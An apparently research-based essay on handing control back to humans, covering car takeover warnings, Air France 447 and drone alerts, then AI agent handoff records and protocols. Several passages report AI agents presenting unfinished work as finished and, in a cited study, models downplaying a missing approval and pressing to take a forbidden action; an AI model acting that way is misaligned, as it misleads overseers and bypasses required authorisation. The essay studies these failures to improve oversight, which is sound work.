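Some people want less information than others, and a participant in Wiehr and colleagues' study suggested that the car should say more only if the driver wants it. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested this idea with 30 people and a small humanoid robot that spoke for the car. On one drive, the robot proactively explained what was happening and why, all at once. On the other, it said only what was happening, and the driver could say "more information" up to twice per event to hear the rest.

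Nine people never asked the on-demand robot for an explanation. Eighteen preferred the proactive robot, mostly because it told them more and they didn't have to ask. They rated the on-demand robot as quicker and easier to interact with, but felt it took more effort. Some participants argued that having to ask could be dangerous during a takeover.

Takeover time did not differ between the two robots. However, Taylor and colleagues started timing when the robot finished asking the driver to take over, so the results leave out any time spent listening before that. All participants also used the proactive robot first, so they already knew what kind of information the on-demand robot could offer. This may be why only three people asked for more information at more than four events.

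Questions are also difficult to handle because a driver who has just looked up from a game may ask about something that isn't happening. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on five traffic scenes. It seemed to answer straightforward questions correctly, but it gave false explanations in response to misleading ones, such as why the car was turning left when it was actually turning right. Newer models are probably better at this, but a system that explains on demand still has to correct the driver's mistake before explaining, which takes longer than an ordinary answer.

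On-demand explanation therefore suits the periods when nobody has to hurry. A driver who has received advance notice could use the interval to ask which lane closes. The engineer with the half-finished migration can question the agent for as long as they like, but they won't ask about a missing approval unless they suspect it is missing, so the agent has to volunteer information like this.

### Warnings in stages

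A staged warning first prepares the driver, then gives the command to take over. *The Sooner the Better*, by Epple, Roche and Brandenburg, points out that a two-step request lets drivers choose when to resume control. The choice itself may be valuable, since the Army aviators described earlier understood their situation better when they had chosen the change of control.

The wording of the first-stage message affects whether it helps. Hasegawa, Wu and Kihara (2024), in *Two-stage transition procedure reduces potential hazards on planned transitions in automated driving*, compared two early messages in a simulator. One told drivers that a takeover request was coming, and the other asked them to stop what they were doing, free both hands and watch the traffic for about a minute before the handoff. Compared with drivers who had no early message, those who received the instruction reacted faster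 to the takeover request and failed fewer of the lane changes that followed, while those who received only the alert did no better.

The plain advance notice that was popular among the tablet players began "Please pay attention to the road", so it was also an instruction, and its popularity may not conflict with this. Drivers also seem to need a good part of the minute. Hasegawa and colleagues found that people's gaze was busy and widespread at first and took roughly 20 to 30 s to settle into a steadier pattern, which they interpret as a sign of growing situation awareness.

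More than two stages can work when the handoff is planned. In *When there is no rush to take over* (Tan and Zhang, 2026), 32 people in a simulator took control at motorway exits after either a single request or a sequence of information, warning and command. With the sequence, they looked at the road and took over sooner, trusted the car more and reported less mental workload. Performance improved especially for drivers who did not start to respond until the final command, so the early stages seem to have helped even people who appeared to ignore them.

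The best interval between warning stages depends on what the driver has to do in that time. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* compared intervals of 3, 5, 7 and 9 s with 32 drivers. The drivers were best prepared after 5 s, when they put their hands on the wheel quickly and understood the situation sufficiently. They took over faster after 5 or 7 s than after 3 or 9 s. For planned handoffs, *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* refers to recommendations of up to 60 s. A few seconds are probably enough to put down a tablet and find the wheel, but forming a stable picture of the traffic takes much longer.

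Experiments with short intervals can easily mislead. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an experimenter released a peppermint scent about 3 s before an audible takeover request. Drivers took over after 2.1 s on average, compared with 3.8 s with the sound alone. But these averages come from six and nine takeovers, because equipment faults ruined many of the planned trials, and only two of the eight drivers given the early scent remembered noticing it. Wang and colleagues rightly present the result as exploratory and do not recommend an interval.

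*Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* warns that long intervals make it harder for drivers to judge how urgent the situation is. One remedy is to make the signal more insistent as time runs out. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the simulated car announced that the automation would switch off in 30 s, then sounded a tone every 5 s and a continuous tone for the last 5 s. A countdown or a moving bar, as in *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions*, can show the remaining time without speech.

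### When the hazard does not materialise

An early notice is a prediction, and it will sometimes be wrong because the fog lifts, the road crew packs up, or the erratic driver ahead turns off. If the car keeps giving unnecessary notices, the driver may learn to ignore them, which would make a real handoff more dangerous.

The closest evidence comes from the experiment with the robots. For half of the participants, one in three pieces of the robot's information about an event was wrong. These participants took 2.45 s to take over, compared with 1.54 s for those whose robot was always right. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these participants checked the road for confirmation first. They also complied with fewer takeover requests with the on-demand robot, but this finding rests on very few cases, because participants ignored only nine requests in the whole experiment. The robot's errors were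 false details about real events, so a notice of an event that never happens might have a different effect.

The objection has little force for planned handoffs. A motorway exit does not disappear, and roadworks on an up-to-date map are usually there. It is much stronger for uncertain hazards, where the designer has to decide how likely a handoff must be before the car mentions it. Suppose that a useful notice brings a benefit *b*, a needless one has a cost *c*, and the probability of a handoff is *p*. Notice is worthwhile if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or

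*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

If the benefit of a useful notice is nine times the harm of a needless one, the car should notify the driver whenever a notice has more than a 10% chance of being useful. But near that threshold, nine out of ten notices would be needless. The formula also treats the harm as fixed, when each needless notice probably makes the driver less likely to respond to later ones. The right threshold is therefore higher than the formula implies, though nobody has measured by how much.

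It is better to word the notice so that it stays true if nothing happens. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* describes an experiment with monitoring requests, which asked drivers to watch the road before a possible takeover request. Drivers who received them took over faster than drivers who received only the takeover request, and kept a longer minimum time to collision. "Possible roadworks ahead, please watch the road" is still accurate if the roadworks have gone, unlike "You will have to take over in 15 seconds". The car can then tell the driver that the road is clear, so that they know why nothing happened and can go back to the game.

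Some warnings aren't followed by a handoff because they let the operator remove the need for one. If the migration agent warns the engineer in the morning that the switch will need the database owner's approval, the engineer can get it while the agent is still copying records. The agent then doesn't have to stop, and the engineer is unlikely to see the warning as a false alarm. A driver usually can't remove the hazard this way, and each monitoring request takes away some of the free time that a Level 3 car is supposed to provide.

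## What to say when seconds count

At a normal speaking pace, a car can say about 12 words in five seconds, and the driver needs most of that time to look up, steer and brake. An urgent message therefore has room for only one or two of the things it could tell the operator: that control is passing to them, what the hazard is and where, what to do next, what the system is doing now, how sure it is, and why it cannot continue.

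To rank them, a designer can ask what the operator would get wrong in the next few seconds without each item, and whether a glance would supply it faster. For the driver at the roadworks, that suggests this order:

| Content | At the roadworks | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control is passing | "Take over" | Otherwise nobody may be steering |
| 2. The hazard and its place | "Right lane closed" | The driver knows where to look and can choose a response |
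| 3. What to do next | "Move left when clear" | The driver can often work this out from the hazard, and a wrong instruction can cause a crash |
| 4. What the car is doing now | "Slowing down" | The driver can usually feel it |
| 5. How sure the car is | "The map shows" | The driver has to take over either way |
| 6. Why the car cannot continue | "Cannot follow temporary markings" | It mostly helps with later handoffs |

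This order is a judgement, and none of the experiments below compares all six items. The best order also depends on the operator and the fault. Someone who has never flown a drone may not know what to do about strong wind, so the instruction should come earlier. The reason the system cannot continue should come earlier when the fault also corrupts what the operator sees. If a car's camera fails, the driver can still look at the road, but a pilot flying at night relies on the same airspeed measurements as the autopilot.

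### What the car is doing, or what is ahead

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared two of these items, the car's current action and the hazard. In their study, 64 students drove a 12 km course in a simulator. The students steered throughout, but the car braked by itself in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian stepped into the road. One group of 16 heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message. Another heard "Obstacle ahead", a "why" message. A third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard nothing.

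Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the combined message. Hearing about the obstacle made no difference to the driving of students who weren't told what the car was doing. Students felt best when they heard only about the obstacle and worst when they heard the combined message, even though those who heard it drove most safely.

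Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" implied that the car was responsible for driving, so the students became passive. They think the combined message was unpopular because it gave people too much to process. Its length may also have contributed. At 150 words a minute, it takes 2.8 s to say, compared with 0.8 s for "Obstacle ahead". The alert and the braking came about a second apart, so the message would have been playing while the car braked.

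The evidence on safety is fairly thin. The researchers recorded six measures of driving, including collisions, and only the road-edge count differed significantly between the groups. Nobody had to take over from the car. But the students did not perform best with the message they liked most, which is a good reason not to choose an urgent message by asking drivers which one they prefer. Their favourite was "Obstacle ahead", the same warning that was of so little use to the Xiaomi driver.

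The Stanford dissertation *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* reports four experiments on similar alerts, two of them in a real car on public roads. Drivers strongly preferred to be kept informed, but they could not process multiple messages when they had to respond quickly.

### Showing what the system perceives and plans

Researchers on military robots have a more general scheme for what an autonomous system should show its operator. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, divides this information into three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The first covers what the system is doing and trying to achieve. The second covers its reasoning, including the constraints it works under. The third covers what it expects to happen and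 how uncertain that is. At the roadworks, the car might show that it is keeping to the right lane, that it cannot follow the temporary markings, and that it will probably leave its lane when it reaches the cones.

Experiments on the scheme usually add one level at a time. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had people direct simulated unmanned vehicles with help from an agent whose recommended plan was wrong in three of eight missions. When the display showed more levels, people made better decisions and trusted the agent more, and their workload and response time did not increase.

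More explanation does not always help, though. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a convoy using a route-planning agent that was right about two thirds of the time. When the agent gave its reasons, people were better at rejecting its bad suggestions. When it gave more detail, they did worse again. Both experiments were about choosing between plans, so they are weak evidence of how much a driver can absorb while grabbing a steering wheel.

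*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested similar information in a car that failed without warning. In such a silent failure, the car does not detect the hazard, so it cannot issue a takeover request. Only a display that is already running can help. In the study, 48 experienced drivers each supervised a simulated Level 2 car through six silent failures. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked vehicle while the car drove on.

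The drivers were in four groups of 12. The first had no extra display. The second had a head-up display that drew coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had not detected. The third saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 s, so a line through the pedestrian warned of a collision. The fourth saw both the boxes and the line.

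Drivers who saw the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a questionnaire where the average was 5.2 and the standard deviation 0.9. They also rated it 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the line. Adding the line, which showed the car's plan, seems to have made drivers less aware, perhaps because it cluttered the view.

Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the failures, and the displays had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues found only an indirect effect, in which the displays were associated with higher awareness, and higher awareness with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure, so success may have raised the ratings. Daylight and a clear view of the hazard had much more obvious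 benefits. At night, drivers took control with about 0.6 s less to spare.

Worryingly, both displays that showed the planned path raised trust, by 16 and 21 points on a scale where scores ran from 0 to 91. The drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to react to a hazard, so the extra trust was poorly calibrated. The display also depends on someone watching the road, so a Level 3 driver who is playing a game will not notice a missing box.

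### What the crew of Air France 447 were told

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority, BEA, reconstructs what the crew could see and hear.

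An alarm and a visual warning signaled that the autopilot had disconnected. Messages on a central display then showed that the automatic thrust control was off and that the flight controls had switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. The real danger was that the aircraft would become too slow, but the display gave a maximum speed and no minimum. BEA notes that this could suggest that the main danger was flying too fast, which might lead a pilot to raise the nose.

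The crew received no message that the airspeed measurements were unreliable. Several of the aircraft's computers had detected the problem, but each generated messages only about the effects on itself. The display had room for seven lines and changed quickly as new messages arrived. One copilot read the messages out in no clear order, and they probably made it seem that many things had failed at once.

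The copilots noticed the bad speeds anyway, and eleven seconds after the disconnection one of them said, "we've lost the speeds". But neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives the pitch and thrust that keep the aircraft in level flight. By then the copilot who was flying had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft was climbing and losing speed. None of the three speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute during this first phase.

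The stall warning was hard to interpret too. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The warning sounded briefly just after the disconnection, then continuously for 54 s from 2:10:51, and neither copilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped, although the stall had become much worse, because the computers rejected the angle measurements whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots.

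This made the warning misleading. When the copilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back, and when he raised it, the warning stopped. The BEA found that at least twice he seems to have reacted to the returning warning by pulling the nose up. The captain had come back to the cockpit at about the time the warning first stopped, and its stops and starts made the situation harder for him to analyse.

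A clearer message might not have saved the aircraft. The crew knew that the speeds were wrong, and neither copilot had practised manual flying or the airspeed procedure at high altitude. In 17 comparable events that BEA studied, pilots rarely used the procedure, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. Still, a message such as "Airspeeds unreliable, hold pitch and thrust" would have given the crew a specific task instead of leaving them to work out the problem. BEA recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning for when the computers detect a specific fault like this one.

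### Sound, display and vibration

The problem was partly that the stall warning was mainly a sound, and the cockpit was already noisy. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 s between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The usual stall-speed marking had disappeared from the speed display, so no specific visual signal backed up the alarm. Studies that BEA cites suggest that people with a heavy workload favour what they see over what they hear when the two seem to conflict, and may not notice a rare alarm.

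The crew probably also felt the aircraft shake. On the A330 this shaking occurs only near a stall, but some of the copilots' training and documents also associated it with excessive speed, and the copilot who was flying may have interpreted it that way. Similarly, a vibrating seat or steering wheel can alert a driver who is looking elsewhere and listening to music, but the vibration conveys very little unless the driver has already learned what it means.

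*The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen et al., 2024) reviews experiments in which combining sensory channels worked better than using one. In one experiment, drivers reacted faster and kept their lane better when a tone accompanied flashing icons. In others, people generally preferred signals that used several channels, but they became more annoyed as channels were added, especially when one was vibration.

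Their own experiment tested speech and icons online with 400 people, who did not need drone experience. Each person watched ten simulated drone flights that ended in a takeover request, and then had 7 s to choose one of six actions, such as going up or landing. Every request began with a beep. One group heard only the beep. A second group also saw the relevant icons highlighted on the display, such as wind speed and altitude. A third group saw the highlighted icons and also heard a sentence such as "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude."

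| Takeover request | Correct choices, all 20 scenarios | Correct choices, 13 selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Beep and highlighted icons | 51.3% | 56.9% |
| Beep, highlighted icons and spoken sentence | 57.3% | 67.6% |

Speech with icons led to the most correct choices, and in the 13 selected scenarios it did significantly better than either alternative. But Gundappa and colleagues chose those scenarios after looking at the results. They left out seven in which people could understand the information and still choose wrongly, or in which the landing options were unclear. Leaving them out makes sense for studying whether people understand a message, but the gain of about nine percentage points across all the scenarios is a better guide to whether they will choose correctly.

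One further group heard fragments such as "Strong wind! High altitude!", which took 2.1 s instead of 3.2 s. Another heard full sentences, with each icon lighting up only when the voice mentioned it. Neither variation improved choices or speed. People who heard fragments made slightly fewer correct choices, though this difference could be due to chance.

The experiment could not show much benefit from brevity, however. Everyone had to wait until 10 s after the first beep before choosing, so the shorter message didn't let anyone choose sooner. The participants also had nothing to do but watch the flight. Fragments may still be better for a driver who has five seconds and has just looked up from a game.

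For that driver, a distinctive tone can signal that the car is handing over control, a spoken message can name the hazard, and a simple picture of the lanes can stay visible in case they miss the words. The car should also clear the game from the central screen and show the picture there, where the driver is already looking.

### One message in three lengths

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h towards the roadworks. The table gives a message for each time budget, spoken at 150 words a minute. The last column shows how much time is left if the driver listens to the whole message before responding, and then takes the average 2.72 s to take over.

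| Time budget | Spoken message | Length | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | "Take over! Right lane closed." | 5 words, 2.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 15 s | "Take over! Right lane closed for roadworks. Slow down and move left when clear." | 14 words, 5.6 s | 6.7 s |
| 30 s | "Take over before the roadworks ahead. The map shows the right lane closed, so move left when clear. The car will keep steering until the first cones but cannot follow the temporary markings." | 33 words, 13.2 s | 14.1 s |

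With 5 s, the driver has to start moving before the message ends, so "Take over" comes first and the hazard follows immediately. The message doesn't say "move left" because a van may be alongside, and a driver in a hurry might obey without checking. After hearing "Right lane closed", the driver can still choose to brake. The message can also omit "roadworks", because the cones are at most 139 m away and the driver will see them on looking up. The car should already be slowing down, which the driver can feel. Under the illustrative distribution of takeover times used earlier, about 7% of drivers would not have touched the controls within 5 s.

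With 15 s, the cones are still about 400 m away and may be out of sight, so the message has to identify what the driver should look for. The driver now has time to check the mirrors, so it is safer to suggest a lane change. "Slow down" comes before "move left" because it is useful even if the left lane is full, and "when clear" reminds the driver that the car has not checked the gap. The message still doesn't explain why the car cannot handle the situation, because a longer message would use up the remaining 6.7 s, which is close to the 6 s buffer that the earlier research on time budgets supports.

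The 30 s message starts more than 800 m from the cones. A driver with that much time may want to put the tablet away before taking the wheel, and needs to know that the car will keep steering in the meantime. The message mentions the steering late because Koo's results suggest that hearing about the car's own actions can make people passive. It uses "The map shows" instead of a confidence figure so that the driver knows where the information comes from and what to check, whereas "87% confident" would not change what they do. The message leaves out "Slow down" because the driver doesn't need to brake yet.

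Even the longest version gives only one short clause to the car's limits and leaves the fuller account for after the handoff.

### Instructions and reasons

The drone experiment is a good argument for telling people what to do. In five of the scenarios, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle in its path, and it could not land where it was. Many participants noticed the warning about the damage and chose to land immediately. An icon showed that landing was impossible, but the request did not highlight or mention it. Several participants said afterwards that they would have liked a hint about the solution. Instructions seem to help drivers too, as in the two-stage experiment by Hasegawa and colleagues.

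Across all the scenarios, people who had both speech and icons chose correctly 57% of the time, so an instruction that people always followed would need to be right only slightly more often to do better. Most engineers could presumably reach that accuracy in a simulator. But a system that can reliably identify the right action can often carry it out itself. Handoffs tend to happen when the system's information or judgement is poor, which is when its instructions are least trustworthy. A wrong instruction may also do more harm than an operator's own mistake, because the operator has less reason to question it.

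On Air France 447, a cockpit display gave the pilots guidance that conflicted with the stall warning. The A330's flight director uses green bars to show pilots how to move the controls to hold a selected path. The bars vanished when the speed measurements failed, then came back by themselves several times. Shortly before the continuous stall warning began, they returned in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The bars therefore directed the pilots to raise the nose, while the stall warning meant they should lower it.

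BEA could not be certain that the copilot followed the flight director bars, but thought it likely. It argued that their return made them more credible, since a pilot would assume the system displays them only when they are valid. They were also bright, central and easy to follow at a moment when little else made sense. The airspeed procedure tells pilots to switch the flight director off, but the crew never reached that step. BEA recommended that regulators review whether the bars should come back without any action by the crew. It also wanted the bars to disappear or display appropriate orders when the stall warning sounds.

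A reason gives the operator some chance of catching a bad instruction. "Move left" is hard to question, but a driver who hears "right lane closed, move left" and sees cones on the left can tell that something is wrong. Similarly, people in the convoy experiment rejected more of the agent's bad suggestions when they could see its reasons. A reason helps less when time is short, because checking it takes attention, and it doesn't help if it is also false.

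When a handoff leaves only seconds to act, the safest instructions are those that make sense under several explanations of what has gone wrong. "Slow down" is sensible for a closed lane, thick fog or a failed camera, though less so with a lorry close behind. If the system gives a more specific instruction, such as to change lanes, it should also state the hazard and the condition that makes the manoeuvre safe. If the data behind an instruction become unreliable, the system should withdraw the instruction and tell the operator it has done so.

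The message should also warn the operator against a natural response that would be a mistake. For the drone, the message would be "Propeller damaged, do not land here." The engineer with the half-finished migration has much more time but needs the same kind of warning about the unapproved switch.

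## What an agent should write when it hands back a long task

An agent that hands back a half-finished migration can write far more than the 33 words of the longest roadworks message. But it may have taken hundreds of steps that the engineer never saw, and the engineer won't read an account of them all. What the agent should include depends first on why it stopped.

### Why control returns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns (the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop) and 500,000 interruptions by users. Its model, Claude, then grouped the reasons the agent stopped and the reasons users interrupted it.

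| Why the agent stopped | Share | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | What each option would change or rule out, which one the agent prefers, and whether its work so far depends on one of them |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | What to run or look at, and what each result would mean |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The possible readings, and the one the agent has assumed so far |
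| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | Which system, for which step, and who can grant it |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The exact action, what it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and who may approve it |

The last column is an inference from what the person has to do next, because Anthropic did not study what Claude wrote at these stops. In the migration, the agent stops for an approval that the engineer reading the record cannot give, so the agent has to name the person who can.

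People interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or correct it (32% of interruptions), or because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). An interrupted agent may be halfway through an action, so its explanation should start with what it had finished, what it was doing and whether anything is still running. It should also list its assumptions, since people often step in to correct a wrong one.

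As tasks get harder, the agent stops to ask questions more often and users interrupt it more often, but the agent's questions increase faster. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and was interrupted in 7.1%. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

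As users gain experience, they interrupt the agent more often and stop approving each action. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Operators have therefore probably seen the least of the work they will have the most questions about.

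These numbers come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, mostly in software work, and Claude did the classifying. Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and a sentence or two is enough after a turn like that. A full handoff record is for the longest turns, which have been getting longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes the previous autumn to over 45 minutes by January 2026.

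### The fields of a handoff record

The record should open with the decision the agent needs and who can make it, since an engineer may read only that line. Any binding conditions, such as a missing approval, should appear next to it.

Next, the agent should state the goal as the outcome the user wanted. A goal such as "move the applications to the new database without losing customer data" lets the engineer judge whether steps such as "copy the tables" were right. It also exposes a misunderstanding before the engineer builds on it.

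The agent should list completed work and checked work in separate fields because it may have copied a table without comparing it to the original. For each check, the agent should record the test, its result and what the test did not cover. Agents sometimes report unfinished work as finished, and no choice of fields can prevent that. Failed attempts need their own field because they often leave no trace in the files. Without that field, the engineer may spend an hour on a fix that the agent has already ruled out.

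The agent should note the time at which it recorded the current state, since the old database keeps changing after the agent stops. It should also list what the engineer can still undo and the step at which that stops being possible. Deleting an unused copy is harmless, but switching back to the old database after customers have started using the new one may not be.

Uncertainty covers what the agent hasn't established, such as whether the billing system also reads the old database. A missing approval is a known reason the switch is forbidden. If the handoff lists both under "open issues", the engineer may treat the approval as one more thing to keep in mind.

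The instructions that agents receive in practice often cover less. Many agents write a kind of handoff record to themselves during context compaction, when a model near the limit of the text it can work with at once summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026) covers progress and key decisions, important context and constraints, the remaining steps and any data needed to continue. It does not mention checks, failed attempts or what can be undone, so the model has to add these without being prompted.

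*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) presents a fuller form for coding agents. Software fills in some fields from the logs, including the changed files, the last test command and its result. A model adds its understanding of the problem, the work completed, the failures it saw, its remaining uncertainty, notes on undoing the changes and a recommended next action. The form has no field for a missing approval or who can give it, which the migration needs but the paper's bug-fixing tasks didn't.

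An engineer can test a handoff record with little effort before relying on it. In an exercise in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the agent writes a handoff file, and the user then asks a new session, which has none of the earlier conversation, to continue from the file alone. If the new session can't identify the completed work, the open issues or the next check, the file lacks a section. The exercise also requires the file to restate every limit on the agent in full, because a reader who never saw the earlier conversation can't follow a reference to it.

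### Protocols and products

*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is one of several recent proposals to standardise how agents contact people. Under its protocol, an agent asks for help when its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its allotted steps. It sends the person its reason for asking, the context and the input it needs. A request for permission blocks the agent until the person allows or denies the action. In a clarification the person picks an option, in a solicitation they supply missing information, and a notification needs no reply. Most of Claude's stops would fit these categories. By a rough count, 48% would be clarifications, 33% solicitations and 11% requests for permission.

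The communications company Twilio has a separate protocol with the same name. Twilio's *Introducing A2H* lists five kinds of message, for informing a person, collecting data, requesting authorisation, escalating to human support and reporting a result.

Both protocols suit questions that a person can answer by pressing a button. In the simulated example from Liang, Cui and colleagues, an engineer picks one of two configuration files and later approves a restart, and the agent does everything else. But someone who has to take over the work needs to know the state of the whole job.

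*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) comes closer to this. Its handoff includes a summary of each task, its status, the next action, any blockers and the policy constraints in force, and the recipient has to accept it before the tasks move. In the paper's example of a shift change at a support desk, the outgoing lead warns that an agent's draft reply quotes an outdated shipping policy and that nobody should approve it as it stands. A record needs this kind of warning, but in the sample message it is in the middle of a free-text note, and someone in a hurry could leave it out. The paper leaves empirical evaluation to future work, and the other proposal has been tested only in its simulated example.

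*Agent-Human Interaction* (2026), a discussion draft for an internet standard, points out a practical problem for all of these schemes, which is that people may reply late or more than once, correct an earlier answer, pass the request to someone else or become unreachable. If the database's owner approves the switch on Thursday after reading Monday's record, they have approved a copy that is three days out of date. A request for approval should therefore specify the state it applies to and when it expires.

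Products already let people take control from agents. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They distinguish interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user operates the browser or does a step of the work directly. Some agents also have a watch mode, which requires the user to supervise them on sensitive sites such as a bank's.

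Stopping cleanly is hard because the agent may be in the middle of an action. Feng, Kim and colleagues ask whether it should abort at once or finish the step, and how a user can safely reverse recent actions. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry describes an agent that asks permission to run commands and edit files, shows a list of tasks and can be stopped at any time. The engineer can see from a task list that "copy customer records" is unfinished, but to resume the copy safely, they also need to know which record was the last to arrive intact.

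A stuck agent may not recognise that it should stop. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, added a second agent that watches for repeated actions and long delays, then hands the task to a person with a summary of what went wrong. The success rate rose from 75.8% to 83.6%. But only three of the 517 monitored runs ended in a handoff, and one of those succeeded, so handoffs account for almost none of the improvement.

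### What a record saves the next worker

When a coding agent stops, a capable successor could work out much of what it needs to know from the files left behind. KC and Budathoki measured how much work this takes. They used 75 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real open-source projects, where a fix counts if it passes the official tests. A model called Qwen started each task, and they interrupted it after its first edit to the code, after its first test result and after its first edit following a failed test. Not every run included a failed test, so this produced 181 interruption points.

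A second agent then continued from an identical copy of the files. It received the files alone or with the full log of the first agent's actions, a free-form summary, or a note with the fixed fields described above. Three models each served as the second agent. The table shows the median number of steps they took and the share of tasks they solved.

| Record | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
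| Files alone | 99 steps, 46.4% | 49 steps, 42.5% | 175 steps, 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 steps, 52.5% | 21 steps, 49.2% | 73 steps, 49.2% |
| Free-form summary | 53 steps, 51.4% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% |
| Note with fixed fields | 55 steps, 50.8% | 39 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

Every form of record reduced the number of steps the successor took, by 20% to 59%. The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent, ranging from 1 to 15 percentage points. The full log produced a statistically significant gain for all three models, but the shorter notes did so only for Devstral.

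Much of Devstral's gain came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already fixed the bug. Devstral broke 14 of these fixes when it had only the files, but only one when it also had a summary. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with a summary, so a plain statement of what already works can be as useful as advice on what to do next.

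Records also helped after a failed test, when the files show an edit but not the test that prompted it. At the 31 points where this happened, Devstral solved 6 tasks from the files alone, 12 with a summary, and 12 with the full log.

The full log did best overall, but it is long. The successor's opening prompt had a median of 7,200 characters with the files alone, about 10,000 with a summary or note added, and 87,000 with the full log. At six characters a word, the summary or note added about 450 words and the log about 13,000. A person who reads 240 words a minute would need about two minutes for the summary or note and 55 for the log, probably more for the log because logs are harder to read than prose.

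Short notes save time by leaving things out, but sometimes they omit information the successor needs. In one task, the note with fixed fields did not make clear whether the tests had passed, and the successor who read it failed, while those given the summary or the log succeeded. In another, only the note with fixed fields led to a solution, because it identified the relevant test and what was doubtful about the first agent's fix. Some successors trusted a mistaken interpretation in the notes, and some who read the full log wasted effort on old dead ends. A short note with links to the exact commands and results in the log would be an obvious compromise, though KC and Budathoki did not test one.

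The main experiment included only one run of each combination, but the savings held up when 40 of the interruptions were repeated three times. All three models were small, with downloadable weights, and well behind the best agents of late 2026. A stronger successor might need the record less or make better use of it.

### How a requirement becomes a caveat

In these coding tasks, a successor that missed something could usually recover it by running the tests, but no test would show that the database's owner hasn't approved the switch. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to such a condition as agents pass work along.

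The tasks were invented office jobs, such as sending a summary to a vendor before a deadline when the required security review was missing. One model reviewed the full case and correctly identified the problem. A model then wrote the handoff, and a model in a separate call acted on it without access to the full policy. In the vendor example, the model writing the handoff mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality and no reason to miss the deadline. The last model acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

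Sun and colleagues use the term "blocker" for a binding condition with four fields. The stop status marks the action as forbidden for now. The prerequisite is what has to happen first, the responsible authority is whoever can make it happen, and the fallback is what the reader may do in the meantime. Across 1,296 runs with six model configurations, they compared handoffs that preserved the condition with handoffs written under various pressures.

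| What happened in the handoff | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action followed |
|---|---|---|
| The condition passed through unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral: the writer left the approval to whoever came next | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated compression: summaries of summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |
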